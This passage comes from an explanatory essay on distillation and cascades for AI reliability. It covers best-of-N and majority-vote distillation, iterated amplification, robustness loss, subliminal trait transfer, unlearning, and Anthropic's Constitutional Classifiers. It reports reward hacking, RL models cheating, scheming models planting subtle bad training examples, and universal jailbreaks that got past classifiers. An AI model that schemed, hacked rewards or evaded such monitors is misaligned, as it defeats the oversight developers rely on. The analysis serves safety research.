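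Their comparison covers average loss on ordinary text, so it doesn't settle whether distillation is worthwhile for reliability. Ordinary training can replace distillation only if the training data contain the same information. Web text doesn't include an ensemble's outputs on doubtful inputs or a filter's rejections, so a developer who wants a model to learn these has to get them from the slow system.

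Using distillation to copy abilities that a model learned by reinforcement learning back into the original base model also seems to take far less computation than the reinforcement learning did. This estimate comes from Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, which is mainly about using distillation to remove misalignment. Its author is less sure about pretraining and does not know, for example, whether distilling from the base model GPT-4.5 could reproduce it with a fifth of the training computation.

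### The best of several answers

Having a reward model pick the best of N answers takes about N times as much inference compute as generating one answer. Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind train a model to write an equally good answer on its first attempt.

They start by working out how likely the best-of-N procedure is to return any particular answer y. If every single answer is rare, this probability is approximately

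N · π(y) · s(y)^(N−1)

where π(y) is the probability that the original model writes y, and s(y) is the share of its answers that score no higher than y. The last factor makes low-scoring answers extremely unlikely. The best of eight answers comes from the lowest-scoring tenth only if all eight do, which happens once in 100 million times.

That system would be very reliable if the reward model detected every failure. But suppose one answer in 10,000 is a failure that the reward model scores above all the others. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers then makes this failure almost eight times as common, and a student that perfectly matched the system would fail just as often. Sessa and colleagues acknowledge that the model exploits errors in the reward model if N, the number of answers sampled, is too large.

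The formula also shows that choosing the best of N is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of roughly ln s(y), which depends only on an answer's rank. Moving an answer from the middle of the ranking to the top raises the reward by 0.69, while moving it from the middle to the bottom 1% lowers the reward by 3.9. Training therefore discourages bad answers more strongly than it encourages excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward hacking less likely.

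A large N makes training slow because the developer needs many answers to every prompt. The practical version of BOND avoids this by repeating a best-of-two step. Choosing the better of two answers from a model that already writes best-of-two answers is the same as choosing the best of four, and ten such rounds correspond to the best of 1,024. For each prompt, the student writes one answer, and an average of its past versions, which lags slightly behind it, writes two. The student learns to imitate the better of those two and gets a penalty if its own answer scores below both.

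On a summarisation task, the reward levelled off early when N was fixed at 4, 8 or 16, but kept rising with the repeated version. With Gemma 7B, an open Google model, BOND earned a higher reward than a standard reinforcement learning method for the same distance from the original model. Google used BOND to fine-tune the Gemma 1.1 models. These experiments measured average reward, benchmark scores and preferences between models. They did not measure how often the student still writes bottom-ranked answers, where a faithful copy would matter most for reliability.

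### The majority vote

A model can also learn from its own majority vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, do this with questions for which they provide no correct answers:

1. Have the model answer a question 64 times.
2. Treat the most common answer as correct.
3. Give each answer a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update the model on 32 of the 64 answers, and continue with the updated model.

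After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, scored 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, up from 12.9%. Its average over three mathematics tests and one science test rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its science score fell slightly. A single answer from the trained model was right more often than the original model's majority vote. The vote improves along with the model during training, so the student's target keeps rising, whereas a student that copied the original vote only once would not be expected to beat it.

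Zuo and colleagues trained their models on the test questions, without the answers, so part of the gain may come from adapting to those questions. That probably doesn't explain all of the gain, since a model trained on one test also improved on the others.

This works on AIME even though the vote initially picked the right answer to only 37% of the questions. 92% of the rewards were still correct because the model's wrong answers were scattered. Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten attempts give one 7, three 3s and six other numbers. The vote picks 3, so the three 3s wrongly earn a reward and the 7 wrongly earns none, but the other six answers correctly earn nothing.

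When a model's wrong answers tend to be the same, training on the majority vote can make them more frequent. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer is rewarded and gains a larger share of the vote in each round. If the earlier model, which is wrong 60% of the time on a few hard inputs, made the same mistake whenever it got one of those inputs wrong, training on the vote would push it towards making that mistake every time. Its repeated answers would then agree, so a system that abstains when they differ would no longer catch these errors.

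Several groups have proposed remedies. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds a tool-based check that can overrule a popular wrong answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only if it meets strict criteria for consensus, and trains the model away from answers that it labels as wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards what minority answers could contribute, including correct answers. None of these changes would help with a consistent blind spot that the model and the added checks share. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still have no formal account of when a model's own labels are reliable.

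Zuo and colleagues' gains also depended on what the model had already learned. When they trained a smaller model separately on each of five difficulty levels of mathematics problems, average accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and by 17 on the hardest.

### Instructions and deliberation

The teacher and the student can even be the same model in different conditions. In context distillation, the teacher is a model that has just read a set of instructions, and the student is the same model without them. The student learns to behave as if the instructions were there. In an invented example, a company puts 5,000 tokens of safety rules in front of every query, and a query and its answer take 500 tokens together. Training the rules into the weights reduces the text that the model has to process from 5,500 tokens to 500. (The real saving is smaller if the company stores the model's calculations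 for the rules and reuses them.)

*ThinkSafe*, described earlier, does this with a short instruction. The teacher is the model given a warning that the request is harmful, and the student learns to refuse without the warning. The student behaved better on average in tests, but it still failed often, so the tests don't show how the method affects rare failures.

The *ThinkSafe* student still reasons at length before it answers. A developer could save that computation too by training the student on the final answers alone. This should work when the model deliberates mainly to recall a rule that it could apply at once. It is less likely to work when the answer depends on a long calculation, because a student that answers immediately can do far less computation.

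### Iterated amplification and distillation

In the methods so far, the teacher has been a fixed system or a model's own vote or choice. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose using the student itself to build better and better teachers. They aim to train AI systems for tasks that are too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system.

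In amplification, which produces the teacher, a person divides a question into easier subquestions, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the results. For the transit designs, the subquestions might concern costs, risks and which passengers each design would serve. Distillation then trains the model to give the combined answer directly, without subquestions. The improved model helps the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

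At first, the model answers at random and the person does all the work, but later the person mainly coordinates. Each round trains the model to imitate a larger imaginary team. If every question has three subquestions, five rounds correspond to a tree with 243 copies at the bottom, but the trained model answers in a single call. People's time is also expensive, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict how the person divides questions and combines answers, and use it to generate most of the training data.

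The method resembles AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and the amplification step is a search that runs the network many times to find better ones. The distillation step trains the network to predict the result of the search, which makes the next search stronger.

AlphaGo Zero can learn from its lost games because the rules of Go determine who won, but iterated amplification has no external measure of success. Its goal exists only in the way the person divides questions and combines answers, so if the person does this badly, the model learns to do it badly too. A group can also go wrong even when each member does its small job properly, because there may be no member who understands what the whole calculation is for.

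Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five artificial tasks. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. A question about 32 shuffles splits into two about 16, each of which splits into two about 8, and so on. In another, the model must find the shortest route through a network. A short hand-written program divided the questions in place of a person.

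The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers. If this carries over to real tasks, people could teach a model to do tasks for which they could never supply enough correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks this way.

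The experiments measured average accuracy, and they show how distillation can lose reliability. The model was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on hard questions than the model was on the easier subquestions, because each hard question required several correct subanswers.

Such errors can grow quickly. If each question has two subquestions, one wrong subanswer spoils the result, and every round of distillation adds an error of d, then the error is about d at the lowest level, 3d at the next, and 31d at the fifth. If d is 0.1%, the model is wrong on 3.1% of the hardest questions. Reducing that to one error in a million would require each round to add no more than about one error in 31 million. This is why Christiano's wider plan includes reliability amplification between the rounds.

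Errors may build up more slowly if the person can notice them. In the shortest-route task, the program checked whether the subanswers were consistent and abstained by returning a question mark if they weren't. It also compared two candidate routes before choosing one. These checks require extra calls during training, but none once the trained system is in use.

Later work has changed both halves of the method. Hubinger's 2020 overview combines iterated amplification with inspections. Whenever the training target changes, the person and the current model examine the model in training, to catch a student that imitates its teacher well but has become dangerous in some other way. Sessa and colleagues write that BOND incorporates the principles of iterated amplification, and that its amplification step is to write several answers and compare their rewards. BOND works on real language tasks, but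 it relies on a reward model to judge answers, so it has the external objective that iterated amplification was meant to avoid. TTRL has no such objective, but it repeats the whole question instead of dividing it into easier ones.

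## What distillation loses and what it passes on

A developer who distils a reliable system into a fast one needs to know how often the student will fail. Whenever the student fails, either it gave the same output as the teacher, so the teacher failed too, or the two gave different outputs. Therefore

student's failure rate ≤ teacher's failure rate + rate at which they differ

Suppose the teacher fails once in a million uses and the student's output differs from the teacher's once in a thousand. The bound then guarantees only that the student fails no more than about once in a thousand uses. Its true failure rate may be far lower, because most of the differences could be harmless, but the agreement rate alone can't establish that. To guarantee at most two failures in a million this way, the student could differ from the teacher at most once in a million uses. By the rule of three, showing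 this takes about three million inputs with no differences.

A computer can make those comparisons without human judges if the outputs are labels or numbers. The bound is useless for free text, since two good complaint letters almost always differ.

A low average imitation loss is not much better evidence, because rare failures hardly affect it, as the earlier example of a hundredfold rise in disastrous answers showed. In general, if the teacher's failure rate is t and the student's is s, the smallest KL divergence compatible with those rates is

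t ln(t/s) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − s))

When t is one in a million, the average divergence must be below about 0.0000003 to rule out a doubling of the failure rate.

If the training inputs include no example of a rare situation, what the student does there depends on how it generalises from the others.

### How closely students match their teachers

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes fidelity (how closely a student matches its teacher) from generalisation (how well the student does on new inputs). Its main measure of fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the student and teacher choose the same class.

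On handwritten digits, a small student network agreed with a teacher of the same design more than 99% of the time once it had enough training images. On CIFAR-100, a student copying a single network of the same design agreed with it less than 80% of the time, even with 50,000 artificial images added to the training set. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best of many methods for varying the training images brought agreement to 86%. Since the student still disagreed with the ensemble 14% of the time, their agreement gives almost no guarantee about the student's rare failures.

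Some of that agreement had little to do with copying. In many cases, students distilled from a separate teacher agreed with the ensemble nearly as often as its own students did, presumably because all of them got the easy images right.

Stanton and colleagues looked for the cause and found that students often failed to match the teacher even on the images they had trained on. One student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on 79% of the training images after the usual 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. The students' size didn't explain the mismatch, since many had the same design as their teacher, and a larger student of an ensemble did hardly any better. Other network designs, larger photographs and film reviews gave similar results.

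A perfect student was possible in that case, because a student with the teacher's weights would have matched its every output. Training found those weights only when it started near them. When Stanton and colleagues started the student 37.5% of the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights, its agreement with the teacher rose to nearly 100%, but starting 25% of the way was not enough.

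Imperfect imitation can improve average accuracy. Some students scored higher on the test than the single network they had copied, which they could not have done by copying it exactly. A student's high accuracy is therefore not evidence that it kept the teacher's reliability.

Later studies found the same gap. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students with higher fidelity gained more from distillation, but fidelity never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that in language models, agreement with the teacher correlated only weakly with the student's performance. Its measures of agreement included the similarity of the two models' texts. Text similarity detects failures poorly because changing a single word can make a safe instruction dangerous.

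### When the members' disagreement disappears

When the teacher is an ensemble, the student's training target is normally the average of the members' predictions, so even a student that reproduces it perfectly can lose information about how the members disagree. For example, ten models might give the answer "yes" an average probability of 90% because all ten are 90% sure, or because nine are certain of "yes" and one is certain of "no". A system that requires unanimity would answer in the first case and abstain in the second. The student has the same target in both cases, so it can't learn to tell them apart.

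Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, train the student to predict the spread of the members' answers as well as their average:

1. Run each training input through every member, and store all the predictions separately.
2. Have the student output one positive number for each class, α₁ to α_K.
3. Use these numbers as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities.
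4. Adjust the student so that the members' stored predictions become as likely as possible under this distribution.

The student's own probability for class c is α_c/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the α values. A large α₀ means the members' predictions are close together. With two classes, for example, α values of (90, 10) and (0.9, 0.1) both give the first class an average probability of 90%. With (90, 10), most members give that class between 84% and 96%, while with (0.9, 0.1), most are close to certain of it and a few favour the other.

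Malinin and colleagues distilled an ensemble of 100 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. Some of the distilled models also trained on the ensemble's predictions for extra images from CIFAR-10. They also tested whether each model was more uncertain about unfamiliar pictures, taken from a different collection. They measured uncertainty by disagreement where a model provided it. The last column gives the chance that a model was more uncertain about a random unfamiliar picture than about a random familiar one.

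| Model | Errors on CIFAR-100 | Unfamiliar picture ranked as more uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 30.4% | 75.6% |
| Ensemble of 100 | 26.3% | 88.4% |
| Student of the average | 28.0% | 73.8% |
| Student of the average, extra images | 28.2% | 80.6% |
| Student of the distribution | 27.9% | 83.8% |
| Student of the distribution, extra images | 28.0% | 86.5% |

The ordinary student kept over half of the ensemble's gain in accuracy but was slightly worse than a single network at recognising when a picture was unfamiliar. Learning the distribution restored most of that ability. The extra images also helped the ordinary student a good deal, so part of the problem was that it had never seen the ensemble's response to such pictures.

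How useful the disagreement among an ensemble's members is seems to depend on the task. On CIFAR-100, it was better than the ensemble's overall uncertainty at identifying unfamiliar pictures (88.4% against 82.4%). On CIFAR-10, the two were about equal, which is closer to what Abe and colleagues found in their study of ensembles.

Each answer still requires running only one model, but the developer must train the ensemble and store each member's prediction separately, which here meant 100 predictions per image instead of one average. The student also has more to learn, and on CIFAR-10 it made more errors than the ordinary student (7.3% against 6.7%).

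The developer also needs suitable inputs beyond the training data, because members disagree less on data they have trained on, and those data therefore contain few examples of the disagreement the student should learn. On an artificial dataset of points in three spirals, the student wrongly predicted agreement in some regions far from the training points. Malinin and colleagues fixed this by adding a ring of distant points, but a developer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will look like has to guess which ones to add.

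The Dirichlet distribution also can't describe every pattern of disagreement, such as ensemble members splitting into several groups. On unfamiliar images, the student's uncertainty estimates were higher than the ensemble's. They still ranked the images well, but a developer couldn't reuse the ensemble's threshold for abstaining.

Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, found that training did not even begin to converge with 1,000 image classes or a translation vocabulary of 40,000 tokens. The original loss produces its largest gradients for classes with very low probabilities, so the student spends its effort on thousands of unlikely words. They first replaced the members' predictions with a single Dirichlet distribution that has the same average and roughly the same spread. Its α₀ is approximately

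(K − 1) / 2D

where K is the number of classes and D is the average KL divergence from the mean prediction to each member's prediction. They then trained the student to match this distribution with a loss that puts more weight on likely classes. This worked on both tasks, and the students' uncertainty estimates were competitive with the ensembles'.

The remedy may be less useful against failures. If a mostly reliable ensemble gives a disastrous word a tiny probability, the new loss gives that word less weight because it is an unlikely class. The student could learn where the members disagree about ordinary translations without learning that one member occasionally favours a disastrous one.

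### Whether robustness carries over

In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) tested whether students inherit their teachers' resistance to attack. They used only unaltered images to distill adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers into a small network designed for mobile devices. They then attacked the teachers and students by slightly altering the images.

| Teacher | Teacher, no attack | Student, no attack | Teacher, attacked | Student, attacked |
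|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized network | 76.5% | 76.9% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| Large network | 84.4% | 92.5% | 45.8% | 5.5% |
| Large network, different robust training | 84.9% | 85.6% | 56.6% | 21.7% |

The medium-sized teacher passed on most of its robustness. The student in the second row lost nearly all of its teacher's resistance to attack, though it was eight points more accurate on ordinary images. A developer who tested only ordinary images would have considered this student an improvement. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 28.4% for a large teacher and 1.3% for its student.

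Goldblum and colleagues' remedy is to search for changes to each training image that mislead the student, and then train the student to give the altered image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original. The loss for an image x is

KL(S(x + δ), T(x))

where S is the student, T is the teacher and δ is the misleading change. With this method, the student of the medium-sized teacher reached 50.2% under attack, which was better than the teacher. The method also worked with the large teachers and on CIFAR-100. However, it brings back the repeated passes that make adversarial training slow, though now through a small network. Goldblum and colleagues also adapted faster kinds of adversarial training to shorten the search.

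*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that even the most robust teachers can produce fragile students when the students train on altered images. The results showed no consistent trend when sorted by the teacher's design, so the difference in size between teacher and student did not explain them.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces the failures to training images that the student cannot classify robustly. If the teacher is confident about these images, the student can match it only by memorising accidental details, which later overwhelm the useful patterns it has learned. A teacher that is uncertain about them puts less pressure on the student to memorise. Lee and Chung found that a teacher's uncertainty on these images predicted its student's robustness well, so the teacher's own robustness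 is not a sufficient basis for choosing it.

Distillation can also damage safety behaviour that the student already had. A common way to distil a reasoning model is to train the student on long worked solutions. Huang et al. and Cho et al. found that the models they tested gave many more harmful answers after this training. Worked maths solutions contain no refusals, so a student couldn't learn caution from them even if the teacher were very cautious. Both studies compared each student with its earlier version, so they don't show how much of a teacher's safety behaviour passes to the student.

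### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a trait that is nowhere to be seen in its training data. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models:

1. Give the teacher an instruction that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
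2. Ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

The student sometimes names the teacher's animal much more often than before. A filter for mentions of cats can't prevent this, because the data contain only numbers.

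Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation suggests why a shared starting point matters. Let θ₀ be the parameters from which both models start, and let θ₀ + Δ be the teacher's parameters, where Δ is a small change that includes the trait. Let J be the matrix of how much each output on the number prompts changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

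ηJᵀJΔ

The inner product of this movement and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative, so the step tends to move the student towards the teacher even though the prompts are unrelated to the trait. If the student started from a different model, Δ would not correspond to any meaningful change in its parameters.

This argument covers only a small training step, and after longer training the student may match the numbers in some other way. It also fits the open-model experiments only loosely, because the teacher there got its trait from an instruction rather than a change to its parameters. In Stanton and colleagues' image experiments, where networks trained for much longer, sharing the teacher's starting weights did not make students agree with it more often.

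Nief and colleagues found the effect in more cases than earlier work had, but it was fragile. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After LoRA training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, the share was 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32, and 10% at rank 512. For the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. Their explanation is that at some ranks, the student can match the numbers only through a change that also affects its preferences.

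The effect also depended on the prompt. The students had trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which tells the model its name. When Nief and colleagues left that instruction out of the test, at most 13% of answers mentioned wolves, whatever the rank. When the opening instruction called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the share reached 98%.

To find where the trait was stored, researchers switched the LoRA update on and off at different words of the prompt. Applying it only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, and applying it at every word except "Qwen" removed the effect.

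A preference for wolves is harmless, and these experiments don't show whether a dangerous trait would pass to the student as easily. But a trait that appears under one opening instruction and almost vanishes under another is hard to find by testing. A developer who tested the student only with a different instruction would probably have missed the preference.

### Abilities left behind

Distillation can also lose abilities that the developer wants to remove. Unlearning methods train a model to stop showing an ability, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, but a little further training can often restore it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the ability was much harder to restore in a new model trained only on the unlearned model's outputs.

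One experiment showed that two models can behave almost identically and still differ in what they could easily relearn. It used a 100-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model trained on the English text only. The English-only model then served as the teacher for two students, the bilingual model and a model with random initial weights. Both students learned to match the teacher's outputs on English and Korean text almost perfectly.

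When Lee, Foote and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual student recovered the language quickly. The student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

Developers do not normally have a model that never learned the unwanted ability, so Lee, Foote and colleagues applied three existing unlearning methods to the original model and distilled each result into a randomly initialised student. All the students resisted relearning better than the models they had copied, and some came close to a model trained without the unwanted data. One method worked less well in arithmetic, where it had preserved only 62% accuracy on the wanted problems, compared with 80% for the best method.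 The student evidently still depends on how well the teacher has separated the wanted ability from the unwanted one.

Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. The student starts from

(1 − a)θ + abN

where θ is the unlearned model's parameters, N is random noise, a sets how much of the original to replace, and b sets the strength of the noise. A larger a makes the ability harder to restore but takes more training to repair. At its strongest setting, this matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. If the developer already plans to distil a model for speed, the additional cost is just the unlearning step.

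The results were weaker on a realistic task. Lee, Foote and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. The method made the knowledge harder to relearn, but the model's score on a general knowledge test was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect that the student needed more distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

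If this kind of removal worked well, it would improve reliability in a way that refusal training can't, because a model that has lost an ability can't misuse it, even on inputs nobody thought to test. But it would prevent only failures that require an ability that can be removed separately from the ones the system needs. It wouldn't prevent a careless payment, which requires only abilities that a useful payment system must have.

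### Distilling away misalignment

Redwood Research applies a similar idea to misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. If developers have a capable model they don't trust and a weaker one they do, they could train the weaker model on the stronger one's work, hoping to transfer its skills without any unintended goals.

The argument depends on developers being able to choose the examples the student learns from. During reinforcement learning, a model may cheat on many of its tasks and still learn useful skills from those attempts, so discarding them all would lose useful training. The model would also learn to get past any filter used during that training. After training, developers can have the model produce work on any tasks, fine-tune it not to cheat on them, and discard the examples in which it still does. If cheating led the model to scheme against its developers,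 a student trained only on the remaining examples might not learn to scheme.

Another hope is that the student would imitate many possible agents instead of becoming a single one with a consistent plan. Some of these agents would be bad at scheming and so easier to catch. Distillation may also use little enough compute that developers could change the examples and try again, if they had some way to measure the result.

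Redwood Research describes several ways this could fail. Some bad examples may be too subtle to detect, and a scheming model could plant them deliberately. Even harmless examples might contain enough information about the teacher for training to recreate its internal structure. The student could also develop the misalignment independently if its training shares whatever caused it in the teacher. Redwood calls such techniques "mildly to moderately promising", and its post presents no experiment of its own.

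Developers might be able to catch subtle bad examples by questioning the student about its training data during training. To imitate an example of hidden sabotage, the student must at some point understand it, and this may happen before the student has become dishonest. Developers could also train the student on the most suspicious examples last.

Whether distillation passes on a hidden property probably depends most on the weights the student starts from. The student is likely to learn any behaviour the teacher shows in its outputs, whatever its starting weights. A student that starts from random weights is unlikely to gain an ability that the outputs never demonstrate, but a student that already has the ability can keep it while learning to behave like the teacher. Hidden traits are most likely to pass on when the teacher and student share a starting model and training changes the student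 only slightly.

This complicates Redwood Research's proposal, because the version that needs the least compute distils skills learned by reinforcement learning back into the base model the teacher started from. A randomly initialised student wouldn't share the teacher's starting point, but would need far more training to become as capable. Nief and colleagues' results suggest that updating all the student's parameters might also help, though they tested only harmless preferences.

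### Whether safety survives inexact imitation

Iterated amplification and distillation, Christiano's plan for building capable systems from weaker ones, trains a new imitator in every round. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the plan might become unsafe at this step. MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, published his criticism with Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky saw an advantage in exact imitation. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test whether it also does something harmful, such as sending hidden phone signals. Training a system to pass the first test does nothing to prevent the harmful behavior. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have all of that person's properties and no others, so it would be just as trustworthy.

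Yudkowsky thought that whether the protection survived small errors would depend on the kind of error. An imitation of Christiano that differed from him only in being slightly less intelligent would probably still be safe, but one that merely seemed human to human judges could do anything those judges couldn't detect. Goldblum and colleagues' results illustrate the difference, since a student can beat its teacher on ordinary inputs and still fail on nearly all inputs chosen by an attacker.

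He also argued that exact imitation is harder than doing a task well. A program that plays Go exactly like a historical master needs more skill than one that beats him. An AI that could imitate people exactly would therefore be extremely powerful, and developers would need to trust it before they could use it. A weaker AI would be less dangerous but would imitate people less exactly. Repeated rounds make the problem worse, because each new model imitates a team of earlier, imperfect imitations.

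Yudkowsky and Christiano had discussed a safeguard that involved training a million different predictors, comparing them, and checking their disagreements against real people. Yudkowsky objected that this would make the system a million times slower. Christiano agreed that this was unacceptable, but said an implicit ensemble or "a tricky distillation procedure" might reduce the slowdown. He had become pessimistic about large implicit ensembles, though, partly because he thought even a million predictors might not be enough.

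The checks could take a long time too. Suppose a bad predictor moves one millionth of the probability from normal outputs to a harmful one. Each comparison with a real person reduces the predictor's odds by only one part in a million, so reaching odds of a thousand to one against it takes about seven million comparisons. In Yudkowsky's version, each comparison needed a person to think for a day. Christiano guessed that a better method would need only a fixed number of comparisons for each bad predictor.

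In response to the main objection, Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, and he did not intend to rely on it. He thought misalignment arose from particular optimisation pressures during training, not from just any error. If developers could avoid those pressures, imperfect imitations would make many mistakes, and might be less competent than the people they imitated, without working towards a harmful goal.

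Christiano proposed two safeguards to make this true. A smarter system would oversee the model in training, with enough access to the model's internal workings to notice harmful side effects. Developers would also use methods such as adversarial training and verification to find or rule out the situations where the model behaves worst. He considered both safeguards hard to achieve but saw no reason yet for extreme pessimism about either. He wrote that if someone convinced him that one of them was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

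## Spending extra computation only on doubtful cases

Distillation replaces a slow, reliable system with a fast copy that may be less reliable. A developer can instead keep the slow system and run it only on the few inputs that seem to need it. In a cascade, a check that uses little computation runs on every input and forwards the doubtful ones to a check that uses more.

### What a cascade costs and what it misses

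If the cheap check costs c₁ per input and forwards a share p of inputs, and the expensive check costs c₂, the average cost per input is

c₁ + p × c₂

Suppose a first check takes 0.5% as much computation as writing an answer, and it forwards 2% of inputs to a second check that takes 25%. Together, the two checks add an average of 0.5% + 0.02 × 25% = 1%. Running the second check on every input would add 25%. The same arithmetic applies to ensembles. If one model answers every input and seven others join it on 2% of them, the average computation is 1.14 times that of a single model instead of eight times.

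A cascade can also reduce false refusals, because the system refuses a harmless request only if both checks flag it. If the low-compute check flags 2% of harmless requests and the high-compute check wrongly confirms 1% of those, the system refuses 0.02% of harmless requests. The low-compute check can therefore flag requests far more readily than a filter that refuses everything it flags.

The drawback is that a failure the cheap check misses never reaches the expensive one. If the cheap check misses a share m₁ of failures, and the expensive check misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the cascade misses

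m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses and a low-compute first check catches 98% of the failures. Even if the more intensive second check is perfect, two failures in a million uses still get through. The developer can lower the first check's threshold to forward 10% of inputs, which raises the added computation in the example from 1% to 3%. But this only helps with failures that the first check scores as at least slightly suspicious.

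The lightweight check is also hard to test. By the rule of three, showing that it misses fewer than one failure in a thousand requires testing it on about 3,000 failures and having it catch them all. Those failures also have to resemble the ones that will occur in use, including those an attacker has yet to invent.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses separate classifiers to stop those models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first published version, from January 2025, was not a cascade. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe one classifier that reads the user's input and another that reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. They trained the classifiers as follows:

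1. Write a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones.
2. Have a language model write requests and answers for every category.
3. Vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
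4. Fine-tune the classifiers on the results, together with a large set of harmless text.

The main threat was a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. In a test with cash rewards, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. None found a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product.

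Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. It added 23.7% to the computation for each answer and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. They tested it with automated attacks, and the share that succeeded fell from 86% to under 5%. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the earlier version, not on the one with these modest overheads.

People attacked a guarded model again in February 2025, in a public demonstration limited to chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system withstood the attacks for five days, but one participant had found a universal jailbreak by the end of the week.

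### How the cost fell

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system in three steps and compared each version with their own implementation of the older design. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computation for the checks | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
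|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier checks the answer together with the request, because text that seems harmless by itself can be harmful as a reply to a particular question. It uses 50% more computation than the older design because a larger model now processes the answers.

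Cunningham and colleagues then put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It used about a third as much computation and forwarded about 10% of traffic. This cascade should take 1/3 + 0.1, or 43%, of the computation needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share they report. Total computation fell by a factor of 5.4, but the cascade was responsible for less than half of this reduction, because an updated version of the larger classifier already needed only a third as much computation as the previous version.

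Since most of the remaining cost came from the check that runs on everything, the next step was to make that check almost free. As a language model writes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the system normally discards after use. A linear probe turns them into a score for how harmful the exchange seems:

z = w · a + b

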